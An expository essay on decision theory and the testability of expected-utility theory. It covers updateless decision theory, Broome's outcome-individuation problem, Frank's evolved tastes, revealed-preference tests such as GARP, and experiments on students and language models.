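In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) explains why an intention isn't a mechanism. Sobel had suggested that someone who wants to be sure she won't answer the door could handcuff herself to the stove, or do "that sort of thing" in her head. But a person in handcuffs may be desperate to open the door, and she can't change her mind if she learns that the house is on fire. Someone who merely intends to stay put can reconsider when she learns something relevant. She also plans around her intention, for instance by turning up the music.

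It is harder to show that an intention isn't just another preference, or that it gives someone a reason to act. In one of Mintoff's examples, a man gets $30 now for agreeing to mow a lawn over the next ten weeks. Before he agreed, he had no reason to mow it. Afterwards, few people would call him irrational for mowing it. Perhaps he wants to be a man of his word, in which case a preference explains why he mows. Mintoff is more interested in the possibility that intending to mow is itself a reason, but leaves the full defense for elsewhere. Sobel compares this idea to magic, because the intention would make the act rational "just like that".

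So MacIntosh's dilemma leaves room for a third possibility, but the reply doesn't show that anything fits it. It does suggest what evidence to look for. If the man had simply come to like mowing, he would probably mow other lawns too, and if a mechanism were driving him, he would mow even after learning that the grass was full of nesting birds he wanted to protect.

Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, answers the other part of MacIntosh's argument, that an agent should drop its policy once the policy has served its purpose. Dean says it would be perverse to call a policy wrong just because the situation it is best for has arisen. But MacIntosh argues in *Preference's Progress* that the disposition's usefulness has changed too, because once the other player has moved, it can no longer win that player's cooperation and can only cost its owner a dollar.

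### Updateless decision theory

A current version of the policy-choice claim sides with Dean. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has an agent rate each complete policy by the beliefs it held before making any observations. The agent then does whatever the best policy prescribes for the situation it finds itself in. It still learns from what it observes, but it doesn't use the new information to rate the policies again. (An older relative is the philosopher Edward McClennen's resolute choice, in which an agent settles on a plan and keeps to it.)

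Suppose a responder that cares only about money will play the ten-dollar game once. Let *q* be the probability that the proposer can see its policy, and suppose that a proposer who can't see it offers $2. A policy of refusing $2 and accepting $5 has an expected payoff of 5*q* dollars, since the responder gets $5 if the proposer can see its policy and nothing otherwise. Accepting both offers pays $2 either way, so the refusing policy is better when *q* is above 0.4. If *q* is 0.7, the refusing policy is worth $3.50, and an updateless responder will refuse $2 even though the offer shows that this proposer couldn't see its policy. If *q* is 0.3, the refusing policy is worth only $1.50, and the responder will accept $2.

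An act-level maximizer accepts $2 in both cases. So does an agent that uses Gauthier's 1994 test, because refusing in a single game leaves it worse off than if it had never committed. "The agent chooses among policies" therefore covers several hypotheses, some of which predict different behavior.

The prediction depends on *q*. In a thought experiment, the author supplies the probabilities, but a real agent has already learned a great deal before it makes any decision, and it isn't obvious how much of this it should ignore when it rates its policies. An observer who can choose the agent's starting beliefs after seeing its reply can explain a refusal by setting *q* above 0.4 and an acceptance by setting it below 0.4. To test the theory, we must find out what the agent believed about proposers without inferring it from the reply we are trying to predict.

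### Rules that look like maximization

The program in the first story follows a rule. *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior* (Isaac 1995) distinguishes two ways in which a rule can govern behavior. Behavior is strongly rule-governed if the rule affects what someone does whether or not it is a good rule to apply in the circumstances. Examples include firms that set prices by a standard markup and households with rigid budget categories. Behavior is weakly rule-governed if people value keeping the rule and consistently weigh this against everything else they care about. For instance, someone might keep most promises but break one to take a child to the hospital.

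Weakly rule-governed behavior fits expected-utility theory fairly easily, because keeping the rule can itself have utility. Strongly rule-governed behavior counts against the idea that the agent is weighing its options, but it can still pass a common test for maximization. Economists often check whether choices are consistent with one another, and as Isaac points out, a rigid habit can meet that standard. A program that refuses every offer under $3 makes consistent choices, so an observer can find a utility function that fits them, even though the program only compares each offer with $3.

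The tests can also make a consistent person look inconsistent, as with the party guest who wouldn't take the last apple. In a similar example that Isaac borrows from Sen, someone always politely takes the second-largest slice of cake and so looks inconsistent to an observer who lists the slices by weight.

For Isaac, this means that economists must ask what motivates people. Maximization has empirical content only when combined with definite assumptions about motives, and without them it isn't even a guide to interpreting behavior.

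### Which of the claims could be wrong?

The complaint that the theory predicts nothing is entirely right about the fitting claim, since the observer can fit a utility function to any policy. Whether it also applies to new preferences depends on which preferences we allow. Isaac considers people who tip in restaurants they will never visit again. We could say they have a taste for tipping, but that only restates what they did. If they have a taste for returning favors, they should also behave differently in other situations, such as when a stranger helps them with their luggage. Similarly, a responder that hates lopsided splits should refuse $2 even when nobody will ever find out, and should perhaps turn down $8 if it means leaving the other player with $2. A responder that merely "prefers to refuse $2 in this game" has no such further behavior to check. (How to limit the admissible preferences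 is a question in its own right.)

Claims about selection and policy choice can fail more directly. If the company's records show that accepting every offer would have earned more than the program it kept, the company didn't pick the policy with the highest earnings. A defender of the claim could say that the company wanted a reputation for toughness, but the defender would then be changing the quantity maximized after seeing the result.

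One can also save these claims by changing the list of options. A responder might convincingly appear to be a refuser but in fact be willing to take $2. Proposers who believe the bluff offer $5, and when one offers $2 anyway, the bluffer gets $2 while a real refuser gets nothing. So if bluffing is possible, the refuser isn't maximizing its earnings. Parfit raised this difficulty for constrained maximization, and Gauthier answered that people are too "translucent" to keep up such a deception. An experimenter could test whether that is true of a given group of responders by having them try to pass as refusers before playing for real money.

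## What may a utility function depend on if the theory is to rule anything out?

If "prefers to refuse $2 in this game" is too convenient a preference to count, some rule has to exclude it. One kind of rule limits which differences between two results make them different outcomes (the individuation of outcomes). Philosophers have argued about such rules mainly through John Broome's example of Maurice.

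Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay behind. His preferences are circular and so violate transitivity, yet he has a sensible reason for each.

### How a cycle disappears

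The usual way to rescue Maurice is to split "home" into two outcomes. He can then rank all four outcomes without a circle:

1. Staying at home without being a coward
2. Visiting Rome
3. Going mountaineering
4. Staying at home as a coward

Home means the first outcome when the alternative is Rome, so he stays, and the fourth when the alternative is mountaineering, so he goes.

The trouble is that redescribing the options can make anyone's circular preferences consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb, who wants only the highest return on his money. Herb picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and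 "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences are no longer circular either.

Three options make three pairs, and an agent who always picks one of each pair can do so in 2³, or eight, ways. Six of these patterns fit a ranking of the three options and two are cycles, so transitivity rules out two of the eight. If we label each option with the one the agent turned down to get it, there are six outcomes, and each appears in only one pair. Transitivity constrains these choices only when two preferences share an outcome, such as the B in "A over B" and "B over C". No two preferences now share one, so transitivity allows all eight patterns, and each fits 90 of the 720 possible rankings of the six outcomes.

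Broome aimed this argument at a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. According to Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), a Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, and transitivity is supposed to be one of the rules that identify them. If any difference may distinguish two outcomes, transitivity rules out no combination of preferences, and the moderate view no longer differs from the basic Humean one.

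### Which differences should count?

Broome argues that rationality sometimes requires indifference. On his view, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really would be cowardly, that makes it worse, so Maurice may treat it as a separate outcome. Herb presumably may not count buying Fiat shares as two different outcomes, because the shares will earn the same whatever he turned down to buy them.

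Someone then has to decide which differences make outcomes distinct. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice expects to watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing that after turning down a real mountain. It is hard to say whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome. If it does, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat next to Volkswagen seems to make his purchase a different outcome too. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why he should follow a rule that ignores something he cares about.

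Broome's cure is also less useful for prediction than for advice. People care about many things that it may not be rational to care about, and a forecast that leaves those things out will be wrong about what these people do, even if the underlying account of rationality is good.

James Dreier would ask Maurice to imagine a choice he can never face, between going mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. He can't face it because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. The four-outcome ranking implies that he would prefer to stay at home. If he says he would still go mountaineering, his preferences are circular even after staying at home is split into two outcomes. Dreier calls preferences about such impossible choices "non-practical", and when they are included, transitivity can again rule out some sets of preferences.

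Filipović replies that Herb could pass this test. If asked to imagine the choice, he might well say that he prefers Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen, and give suitable answers to the other questions too. He would then count as rational, though his choices would be as circular as before. This is a serious objection to Dreier's test as a standard of rationality. It matters less for whether the theory is testable, since some people in Herb's position would fail the test. But testing the theory this way relies on what people say about choices they can't make.

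We could test Maurice's ranking by letting him choose among all three options. Staying at home still means turning down the mountains, so it is still cowardly, and his ranking predicts that he will go to Rome. If he stays at home, the ranking was wrong. Herb's labels give no such prediction, because Fiat is now offered alongside both Renault and Volkswagen. So calling an option cowardly to explain one choice has consequences for another, while a label that only records what was on offer may have none.

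Mamou, replying to Broome in 2020, argued that decision theory doesn't have this problem because it presupposes a description that contains everything that matters to the agent. If cowardice matters to Maurice, there are four outcomes and his preferences are consistent. If it doesn't, there are three and he is irrational. He can't start with three and switch to four when someone points out that his preferences are circular. Some other theory has to determine which description is correct.

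This stops people from redescribing their options after the fact. But what Herb turned down matters a great deal to him, so the complete description of his options will include it. Filipović thinks this will happen in nearly every case. An agent with circular preferences must value some option differently depending on the alternative, and will usually have a reason for doing so. If what matters to the agent determines both what the outcomes are and how they rank, the ranking will hardly ever fail to be transitive.

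It is also unclear whether a complete description exists. *Rational Powers in Action*, a book about practical rationality, denies that decision theory can reach one by adding detail. The author's post *Rational Powers in Action II*, which discusses the book, gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears. She might still take a perfect pear over a dry, poor-quality apple. However carefully we specify the two fruits, a further detail could reverse her preference.

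An experimenter can still make modest use of Mamou's idea by asking people to list what matters to them before they make any choices. The list may be incomplete, but nobody can add to it later to explain away circular choices.

### Going back to plain outcomes

Filipović's general objection is a dilemma. If the agent's own interests determine which outcomes count as different, the theory permits almost anything. If something else determines it, we need a further theory of what people ought to care about, and rationality is no longer just a matter of consistency. That theory would probably have to vary with circumstances, since what counts as cowardly depends on where a person lives.

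The money pump argument doesn't help decide what a utility function may depend on. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a dollar to exchange it for a trip to Rome and another to exchange Rome for staying at home. When someone then offers him mountaineering, he pays a third dollar to avoid being a coward. He is back where he started with three dollars less, although his ranking is transitive once staying at home after refusing mountaineering counts as a fourth outcome. Broome thinks the last trade is unfair because offering him the mountains spoiled the stay at home he had just paid for, as though the trader "stole his shirt and then sold it back to him." Filipović answers that the trader didn't use any knowledge that Maurice lacked. If transitive preferences don't protect people from this kind of trade, the money pump isn't a reason to have them.

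Filipović would therefore give up fine distinctions between outcomes. An outcome should be something a person can choose and get regardless of the other options, so staying at home is the same outcome no matter what Maurice turned down. Maurice's preferences then violate transitivity, and Filipović concludes that rationality doesn't require transitivity in every situation. Maurice could use a different method, such as taking the first acceptable option he comes across.

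That is a serious problem for a theory of rationality, but a theory that describes behavior can accept it. With three plain outcomes, Maurice's choices are evidence against expected-utility theory as a description of him. The theory may still describe other people well, and it has empirical content because it could have been wrong about them too.

Plain outcomes can still include some history. Filipović allows that $100 someone stole is different from $100 someone received as a gift, since a person can have either one regardless of the alternatives. In the ten-dollar game, a responder could dislike a lopsided split such as "$2 for me and $8 for the other player" under the same rule, since that result is possible whatever else was on offer. The rule would not allow a taste for refusing as such, like preferring "$0 after refusing $2" to other ways of getting $0, because nobody can refuse $2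 without having had the chance to take it.

### Frank's complaint about tastes

Even after we fix the outcomes, the agent may like any of them. The economist Robert Frank complained in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that if a standard of rationality accepts any taste, every act is rational, because we can always suppose that the person had a taste for it. Elsewhere Frank describes the textbook approach, which leaves people's tastes up to them and requires only that they pursue those tastes efficiently. This approach has "obvious flexibility" and can easily accommodate an anonymous gift to charity.

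The opposite extreme is to allow only selfish tastes. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Frank reports biologists' message that natural selection "will cull out any organism that forgoes opportunities for personal gain." This view makes plenty of predictions, but many are wrong. Frank thought it survived anyway because its critics "have failed to come forward with an alternative theory," as he says at the end of the book, in a passage quoted in Collins's *A critique of behavioural economics from 1988*.

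Frank's own alternative is to admit a taste only if people who have it could survive material competition. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank 1987) develops a model of this kind, in which tastes emerge because they help people commit themselves to acts that will later look unattractive. For example, a blush can give away a lie and cause great embarrassment, but someone known to blush is easier to trust. A tendency that hurts someone at one moment can therefore leave them better off over many dealings.

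### The ten-dollar game under tighter limits

How much would a restriction to material payoffs exclude? Suppose the responder in the ten-dollar game may face any of three cases. The proposer may see its policy and make whichever offer is most profitable. Or the proposer may not see the policy, and offer either $2 or $5. The responder then earns:

| Responder's policy | Proposer sees the policy | Doesn't see it, offers $2 | Doesn't see it, offers $5 |
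|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | $2 | $2 | $5 |
| Refuse only $2 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Refuse only $5 | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the utility function may be anything at all, every policy is allowed, since Shah's construction supplies a utility function for each.

Now let utility be money, but allow the responder to believe anything about which case it will face. Refusing both offers earns nothing in every case, while accepting both earns at least $2. No belief can make refusing both the best policy, so the theory rules it out. The other three remain. Refusing only $5 survives because the responder may be certain that a proposer who can't see its policy will never offer $5. It then earns exactly as much as accepting both. (The responder must also think that the proposer has at most a 40% chance of seeing its policy, or refusing only $2 would be better.)

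That certainty is a convenient assumption, so suppose the responder must give each case some chance. Accepting both offers is then better than refusing only $5, because it earns $5 more in the third case and the same in the other two. The two remaining policies differ only in whether the responder accepts $2. Refusing it gains $3 if the proposer sees the policy, loses $2 if a proposer who doesn't see it offers $2, and makes no difference in the third case. Refusing is therefore better if the first case is more than two-thirds as likely as the second.

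To get a single prediction, we have to fix the probabilities. Observability is the probability that others can tell an agent's disposition before they deal with it. Call it *p*, and suppose that proposers who can't see the policy always offer $2. The calculation is then the same as for the updateless responder, so the theory predicts that this one will refuse $2 exactly when 5*p* is greater than 2, which means when *p* is above 0.4. (At exactly 0.4 it may do either.)

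The threshold depends on what the other proposers do. If half of those who can't see the policy offer $5 anyway, refusing $2 loses the responder money less often, and the threshold falls to 0.25. The prediction also has a small gap when *p* is below 0.4 and none of the proposers who can't see the policy offers $5. A responder that accepts $2 then never receives a $5 offer, so the theory doesn't predict what it would do with one. If there is any chance of such an offer, however small, the responder should accept it.

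### When is a policy best under some belief?

The first of these exclusions rests on a general result. A mixture of policies picks one of them at random, with fixed probabilities. It strictly dominates a policy if its expected payoff is higher in every case. When there are finitely many policies and cases, a policy is best under some belief exactly when no mixture strictly dominates it. David Pearce proved this for games in 1984, and Abraham Wald had obtained closely related results about statistical decisions in the 1940s.

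Half of the proof is easy. If a mixture earns more than a policy in every case, it earns more on average, whatever the probabilities of the cases. At least one policy in the mixture must then earn more on average than the dominated policy, so the dominated policy can't be best.

The other half starts with a policy that no mixture strictly dominates. Each mixture corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its advantages over that policy, one for each case. These points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points stays inside the set. No point has only positive coordinates, because the mixture it represents would then strictly dominate the policy. A flat surface can therefore separate the set from the region where every coordinate is positive. The tilt of this surface gives each case a weight that is zero or more. When scaled to add up to 1, these weights are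 probabilities under which no mixture does better than the policy.

Mixtures matter because a policy can be impossible to justify under any belief even if no single alternative always beats it. Suppose a broker charges the responder 50 cents to toss a coin and commit it either to accepting both offers or to refusing only $2. The responder's average earnings are $3, $0.50 and $4.50 in the three cases. Accepting both earns less than hiring the broker in the first case, and refusing only $2 earns less in the second. But a responder that tosses its own coin averages $3.50, $1 and $5, which is better in every case, so no belief could justify hiring the broker.

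If the responder must give every case a positive probability, the condition is stricter. A policy is then best under some belief exactly when no mixture of policies does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Refusing only the $5 offer fails this condition because accepting both offers never does worse and sometimes does better.

These results show that an observer who insists that utility is money, but lets the responder believe anything, can rule out only one policy in four in the ten-dollar game. The refuser and the responder that accepts everything both still count as maximizers. To tell whether either is making a mistake, the observer needs evidence about observability.

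The observer also needs to know how much the responder values each sum. The threshold of 0.4 assumes that $5 is worth two and a half times as much as $2. Suppose instead only that utility depends on money and rises with it, and let *v* be the utility of $2 on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $5 has utility 1. Refusing $2 is then the better policy when *p* is greater than *v*, so a more cautious responder, whose *v* is higher, needs more observability.

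We can measure *v* outside the game, from the responder's choices between $2 and lottery tickets for $5, so the observer can't freely adjust it to fit the responder's behavior in the game. If proposers who can't see the policy always offer $2, choosing a policy is the same kind of choice. A policy of accepting $2 brings in $2 for certain, and a policy of refusing it brings in $5 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Suppose a responder would strictly rather have a ticket with a 50% chance of $5 than have $2, but accepts $2 in the game when it knows that *p* is 0.5. Then it isn't maximizing over policies, at least if it cares only about its own money.

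### Is Frank's remedy circular?

Frank's remedy would be circular if our only evidence that a taste could survive competition were that people have it. The ten-dollar game shows how to avoid the circularity, and how little the remedy rules out if we apply it loosely.

The dominance result also applies to a large population of responders who meet the three cases with certain frequencies, if the policies that earn the most money spread. Frequencies then replace beliefs, and average earnings replace expected payoffs, so we can use the result to work out which tastes could do best in some environment. A taste for refusing everything could never do best, but a taste for refusing only $5 could at least tie for first place if people were generally bad at reading one another and nobody who couldn't see a responder's policy ever offered $5. Requiring that a taste "could survive material competition"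 therefore rules out very little if we may imagine whatever past we like.

The remedy becomes much stronger once someone measures how often proposers recognize refusers. If they do so 60% of the time and otherwise offer $2, refusers average $3 and should do better than responders who accept everything. At 20%, refusers average $1 and should become rarer. An experimenter could estimate the rate by letting proposers talk to responders for a few minutes, asking the proposers to guess who will refuse $2, and checking their guesses. Because the estimate comes from those guesses, the argument doesn't assume that a taste for refusing pays.

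The result also depends on which dispositions are competing. A bluffer that is always mistaken for a refuser earns $5, $2 and $5 in the three cases, so it never earns less than a real refuser.

This is why the blush matters. Suppose that proposers who look closely enough to recognize a refuser also catch a bluffer with probability *d*, and that a bluffer they catch gets $2. If all other proposers offer $2, a real refuser does better than a bluffer when *p* exceeds 2/(2 + 3*d*). This threshold is still 0.4 when every bluff fails, but it rises to about 0.57 when half of them fail. When no bluff fails, a real refuser can never do better than a bluffer. Frank's remedy therefore needs evidence about both how well people can recognize a real disposition and how well others can fake one.

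Some economists have worked out in detail which tastes selection would favor. Robson contrasts this approach with deriving choices from axioms, because economists who use it try to explain how particular preferences could realistically have displaced their rivals. Alger and Weibull specify an environment mathematically and find that natural selection favors people who combine self-interest with morality, in the sense that they judge an act partly by what would happen if others did the same. Such people contribute to public goods and make fair offers. Alger and Weibull derive these conclusions from the assumed environment, so the reasoning isn't circular, but they call their environments "starkly simplified". Anyone who applies the results to real people has to show that those people, or their ancestors, lived in an environment similar in the relevant respects.

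That can be difficult. Suppose people refuse $2 from strangers in a laboratory where nobody could have known their dispositions, so refusing gains them nothing. A defender of Frank's remedy can answer that the taste developed in small groups whose members knew one another well, and that people brought it into the laboratory. This is plausible, but the explanation then depends on how well people in those groups could recognize a refuser. If the only reason to think that observability was above 0.4 is that people refuse $2 today, the explanation is circular.

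## How is the testability of expected utility measured, and what have tests found?

An observer who fixes the outcomes in advance can test expected-utility theory without knowing anything about the agent's past, tastes or beliefs. The observer checks whether any utility function fits a finite list of the agent's choices. No utility function fits the circular choices in Mongin's example.

Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, prove that finite data can refute all of a theory's claims if and only if we can rewrite the theory as a list of finite combinations of observations that cannot occur. Most of utility maximization meets this condition. For example, the transitivity axiom rules out a combination of three observations.

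One part of the theory isn't testable, because choice data can show that an agent has no consistent ranking, but not that it has a consistent ranking that no utility function represents. For example, a shopper might always want more water and consider bread only to break ties. If the quantities can be any positive numbers, no utility function represents this ranking, but every finite list of the shopper's choices fits some utility function.

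The observer must also be able to see that one option is *not* as good as another. Chambers and colleagues note that if the data only show that one option is at least as good as another, indifference between all options is consistent with any data.

### Two purchases that contradict each other

Economists get evidence of strict preference by watching how people spend money and assuming that they prefer more to less. Suppose water costs $1 a bottle and bread $2 a loaf, and an agent buys 2 bottles and 4 loaves for $10. Later water costs $2 and bread $1, and the agent buys 4 bottles and 2 loaves, again for $10. Each time, the other bundle would have cost $8, so the agent could have bought that bundle and $2 worth of extra food. The first purchase shows that the agent strictly prefers 2 bottles and 4 loaves to 4 bottles and 2 loaves, and the second shows the opposite.

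The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids contradictions like this in chains of any length. If a chain of purchases shows that bundle X is at least as good as bundle Y, then X must not have been cheaper than Y when the agent bought Y. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function makes every purchase the best one the agent could afford. That function can always have diminishing returns, so purchases of this kind can't refute diminishing returns unless they also violate GARP.

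The theorem works by turning the search for a function into a search for a few numbers. Give each purchase *t* a utility level *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, which stands for the value of an extra dollar at the time. For every pair of purchases *s* and *t*, the numbers must satisfy

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at prices *t* − cost of bundle *t* at prices *t*).

In the example, this requires *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

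When suitable numbers exist, they define the utility function. A bundle's utility is the smallest value, across all purchases *t*, of *u*ₜ + λₜ × (the bundle's cost at prices *t* − the amount spent at *t*). The inequalities guarantee that the bundle bought at *t* has utility *u*ₜ. Any other bundle the agent could have afforded at *t* has utility of at most *u*ₜ, because the term in brackets is zero or negative.

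Real choices nearly always contain some mistakes, so economists also measure how badly those choices violate GARP. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction we can multiply every budget by without leaving a contradiction. If we shrink the budgets from $10 to $8, each rejected bundle costs the whole budget, so neither purchase shows a strict preference. With anything over $8 the contradiction returns, so the index is 0.8. We could say that the agent wastes up to 20% of its money.

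Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the one the agent bought. Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In the example, a trader could buy each bundle for $8 at the prices where it is cheaper and sell it to the agent for $10 at the other prices, making $4 on sales of $20.

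An agent can get a perfect score without comparing any bundles. A program that always halves its budget and spends one half on water and the other on bread satisfies GARP, because its purchases maximize the sum of the logarithms of the two quantities.

### Testing for expected utility when beliefs are unknown

GARP tests whether an agent maximizes some utility function over bundles, but not whether the agent weights outcomes by their probabilities. Testing that requires purchases whose value depends on an uncertain event.

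Suppose an agent can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. When both cost $1, the agent buys 2 rain tickets and 4 dry tickets for $6. On another occasion, the chance of rain is the same, but rain tickets cost $2 while dry tickets still cost $1. The agent then buys 8 rain tickets and 3 dry tickets for $19. These purchases satisfy GARP, since the second bundle would have cost $11 on the first occasion, when the agent spent only $6.

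But no expected-utility maximizer with diminishing returns to money would make both purchases, whatever it believes about the weather. Let *q* be its probability of rain and *u*′(*x*) the utility of a little more money when it has *x* dollars. An expected-utility maximizer buys each kind of ticket until the last dollar spent on either kind adds the same expected utility. The first purchase implies that *q* × *u*′(2) equals (1 − *q*) × *u*′(4), and the second that *q* × *u*′(8) is twice (1 − *q*) × *u*′(3). With diminishing returns, *u*′(8) is no greater than *u*′(2), and *u*′(3) is no less than *u*′(4). So *q* × *u*′(8) is at most (1 − *q*) × *u*′(3), which contradicts what the second purchase implies.

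In 2015 the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito turned this reasoning into a complete test, which Andrews sets out. We list pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff of each pair first, so that every state of the world and every purchase appears equally often in first and second place. We then divide the price of the larger payoff in each pair by the price of the smaller one and multiply these ratios. The product must not exceed 1 for any such list. In the example, the pairs are 8 and 2 dollars if it rains, and 4 and 3 dollars if it stays dry. The price ratios are 2/1 and 1/1, so the product is 2 and the agent fails.

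The balancing cancels out the agent's beliefs, since each state's probability appears as often in the numerator as in the denominator. The value of an extra dollar on each occasion cancels for the same reason. Echenique and Saito proved that choices pass every such comparison if and only if one set of beliefs and one increasing utility function with diminishing returns fit all the choices.

An agent that likes risk can fail this test and still maximize expected utility. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, developed a test that allows for such agents when the probabilities are known. The test lists every payoff the agent chose, plus zero, and builds a grid of all the bundles made up of those payoffs. If a utility function makes each choice better than the other affordable bundles on the grid, then some utility function makes each choice the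 best of all the affordable bundles, including the infinitely many that aren't on the grid.

### How many questions can a theory always survive?

Passing a test does little to support a theory that could hardly have failed it. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, imagine a theorist, Alice, who designs a questionnaire to support her theory, and a journal editor, Bob, who suspects that no set of answers could have refuted it. Bob can rule this out if the questionnaire has more questions than the theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the length of the longest questionnaire that is compatible with the theory however people answer it.

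For example, suppose a theory says that an agent maximizes expected money and that tomorrow will be either rainy or dry. Alice could ask whether the agent would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Either answer fits some probability of rain. If she also asks about paying 60 cents, the agent would refute the theory by buying the ticket at 60 cents but not at 30. Any other pair of questions also has a combination of answers that would refute the theory, because every choice between two bets on the weather depends on whether the probability of rain is above or below some cutoff. Two cutoffs divide the possible probabilities into at most three ranges, so at least one of the four combinations of answers fits no probability of rain, and the VC dimension is therefore 1.

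Basu and Echenique show that for expected-utility theory the VC dimension grows only linearly with the number of states of the world. With 10 states, 11 questions are enough to satisfy Bob. They compare this with two theories that economists developed to explain why people avoid bets with unknown odds:

| Theory | How the agent treats uncertainty | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | It has one probability for each state | Grows linearly with the number of states |
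| Choquet expected utility | Its degrees of belief need not add up like probabilities | Grows exponentially |
| Maxmin expected utility | It has a set of probability distributions and uses the worst one for each option | Infinite with three or more states |

For Choquet expected utility, Bob would need more than 250 questions with 10 states and more than 180,000 with 20. For maxmin expected utility with at least three states, no number of questions would be enough. A preference for $1 for certain over $2 for certain would still refute maxmin expected utility. But Bob can't tell from the length of a questionnaire whether its questions could have refuted the theory, so he has to look at the questions themselves.

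These results assume that agents care only about expected money. If the utility function is free as well, the VC dimension of all three theories goes up. With infinitely many options and no restriction except that the agent ranks them consistently, it is infinite, because Alice can ask only about pairs that have no option in common. (Labeling each of Maurice's options with what he had turned down had the same effect.)

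### Would a random chooser pass?

The VC dimension describes the questionnaire that is easiest to pass, out of all possible ones. The power of a particular questionnaire is how often someone who isn't maximizing anything would fail it.

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between each pair of options. With three options, six of the eight possible patterns of choice fit a ranking, so the coin-tosser passes 75% of the time. With five options there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 fit a ranking, so the pass rate falls to about 12%. Passing a transitivity test on three options is therefore weak evidence unless the experimenter repeats the test many times. Tests with budgets can also be weak, because an agent that always spends everything can't violate GARP if prices never change.

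In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) carefully considered the power of their tests on people. Each of their 168 students divided 50 budgets among three kinds of tokens. Each kind paid out in one of three equally likely states, and the prices varied from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid the student for it.

The researchers calculated three efficiency scores for each student. The first is Afriat's index. The second also requires the student to respect stochastic dominance, which means never passing up a better chance of a high payoff when nothing else gets worse. If the purchase of 2 bottles and 4 loaves had been of tokens for two equally likely states, it would have violated dominance, because buying 4 and 2 instead would have given the same chances of the same winnings for $8 rather than $10. Testing for dominance can reveal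 this mistake from a single purchase, which testing for GARP can't do. The third score requires the choices to fit expected utility.

Dembo and colleagues measured the power of the third test by simulating people who choose at random but always respect dominance. Just over 20% of these simulated people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with three states, compared with more than 80% with two states.

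Earlier evidence for expected utility therefore looks weaker. Polisson and colleagues analyzed three experiments with two states and found that about half of the people who came reasonably close to satisfying GARP also came close to fitting expected utility. Many of that half might have come close to fitting expected utility just by respecting dominance.

### What people do

Nobody in the three-state experiment fitted expected utility perfectly:

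| Requirement | Students who met it perfectly | Students who scored above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function fits | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| The function also respects dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| The function is an expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

Most students who failed expected utility had already failed the dominance requirement. At the 0.95 threshold, 72% of the students failed dominance, while only about 12% passed it but failed expected utility. The average score was 0.875 for dominance and 0.852 for expected utility, and 65 of the 168 students had the same score on both.

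The gap between those scores is the most that any theory can gain by dropping the independence axiom but keeping dominance. Many economists developed such theories in response to Allais's experiment. They can explain his results, but Dembo and colleagues' data suggest that they would describe most of the students only slightly better than expected utility does. Theories that allow circular preferences don't help either, because every student who violated GARP also made at least one pair of purchases that directly contradicted each other, as in the example with water and bread.

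Some students followed recognizable rules. One always bought nearly equal numbers of all three tokens, which fits extreme caution. Another spent almost everything on the cheapest token, which fits maximizing expected money. A third spent about the same amount on each token, as a maximizer with logarithmic utility would. A fourth often bought equal numbers of two tokens even when their prices differed. This pattern is consistent with dominance, but no expected-utility function explains it.

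Expected-utility theory is clearly falsifiable here, and it is false as an exact description of these students. Whether it is a good approximation depends on how much error we allow. More students pass at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.95, so a defender could also protect the theory by choosing the threshold after seeing the scores.

### Are language models more consistent?

Researchers have also run consistency tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models can answer far more questions than people can. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, payments over time, sharing with others, and food. The model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people score in comparable experiments. Andrews cautions that these tests used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets.

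Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied what models value more broadly by making them choose between pairs of statements drawn from 510 outcomes in 30 categories. They reported that the models' preferences were transitive and stable, that a utility function could represent them, and that larger models were more consistent.

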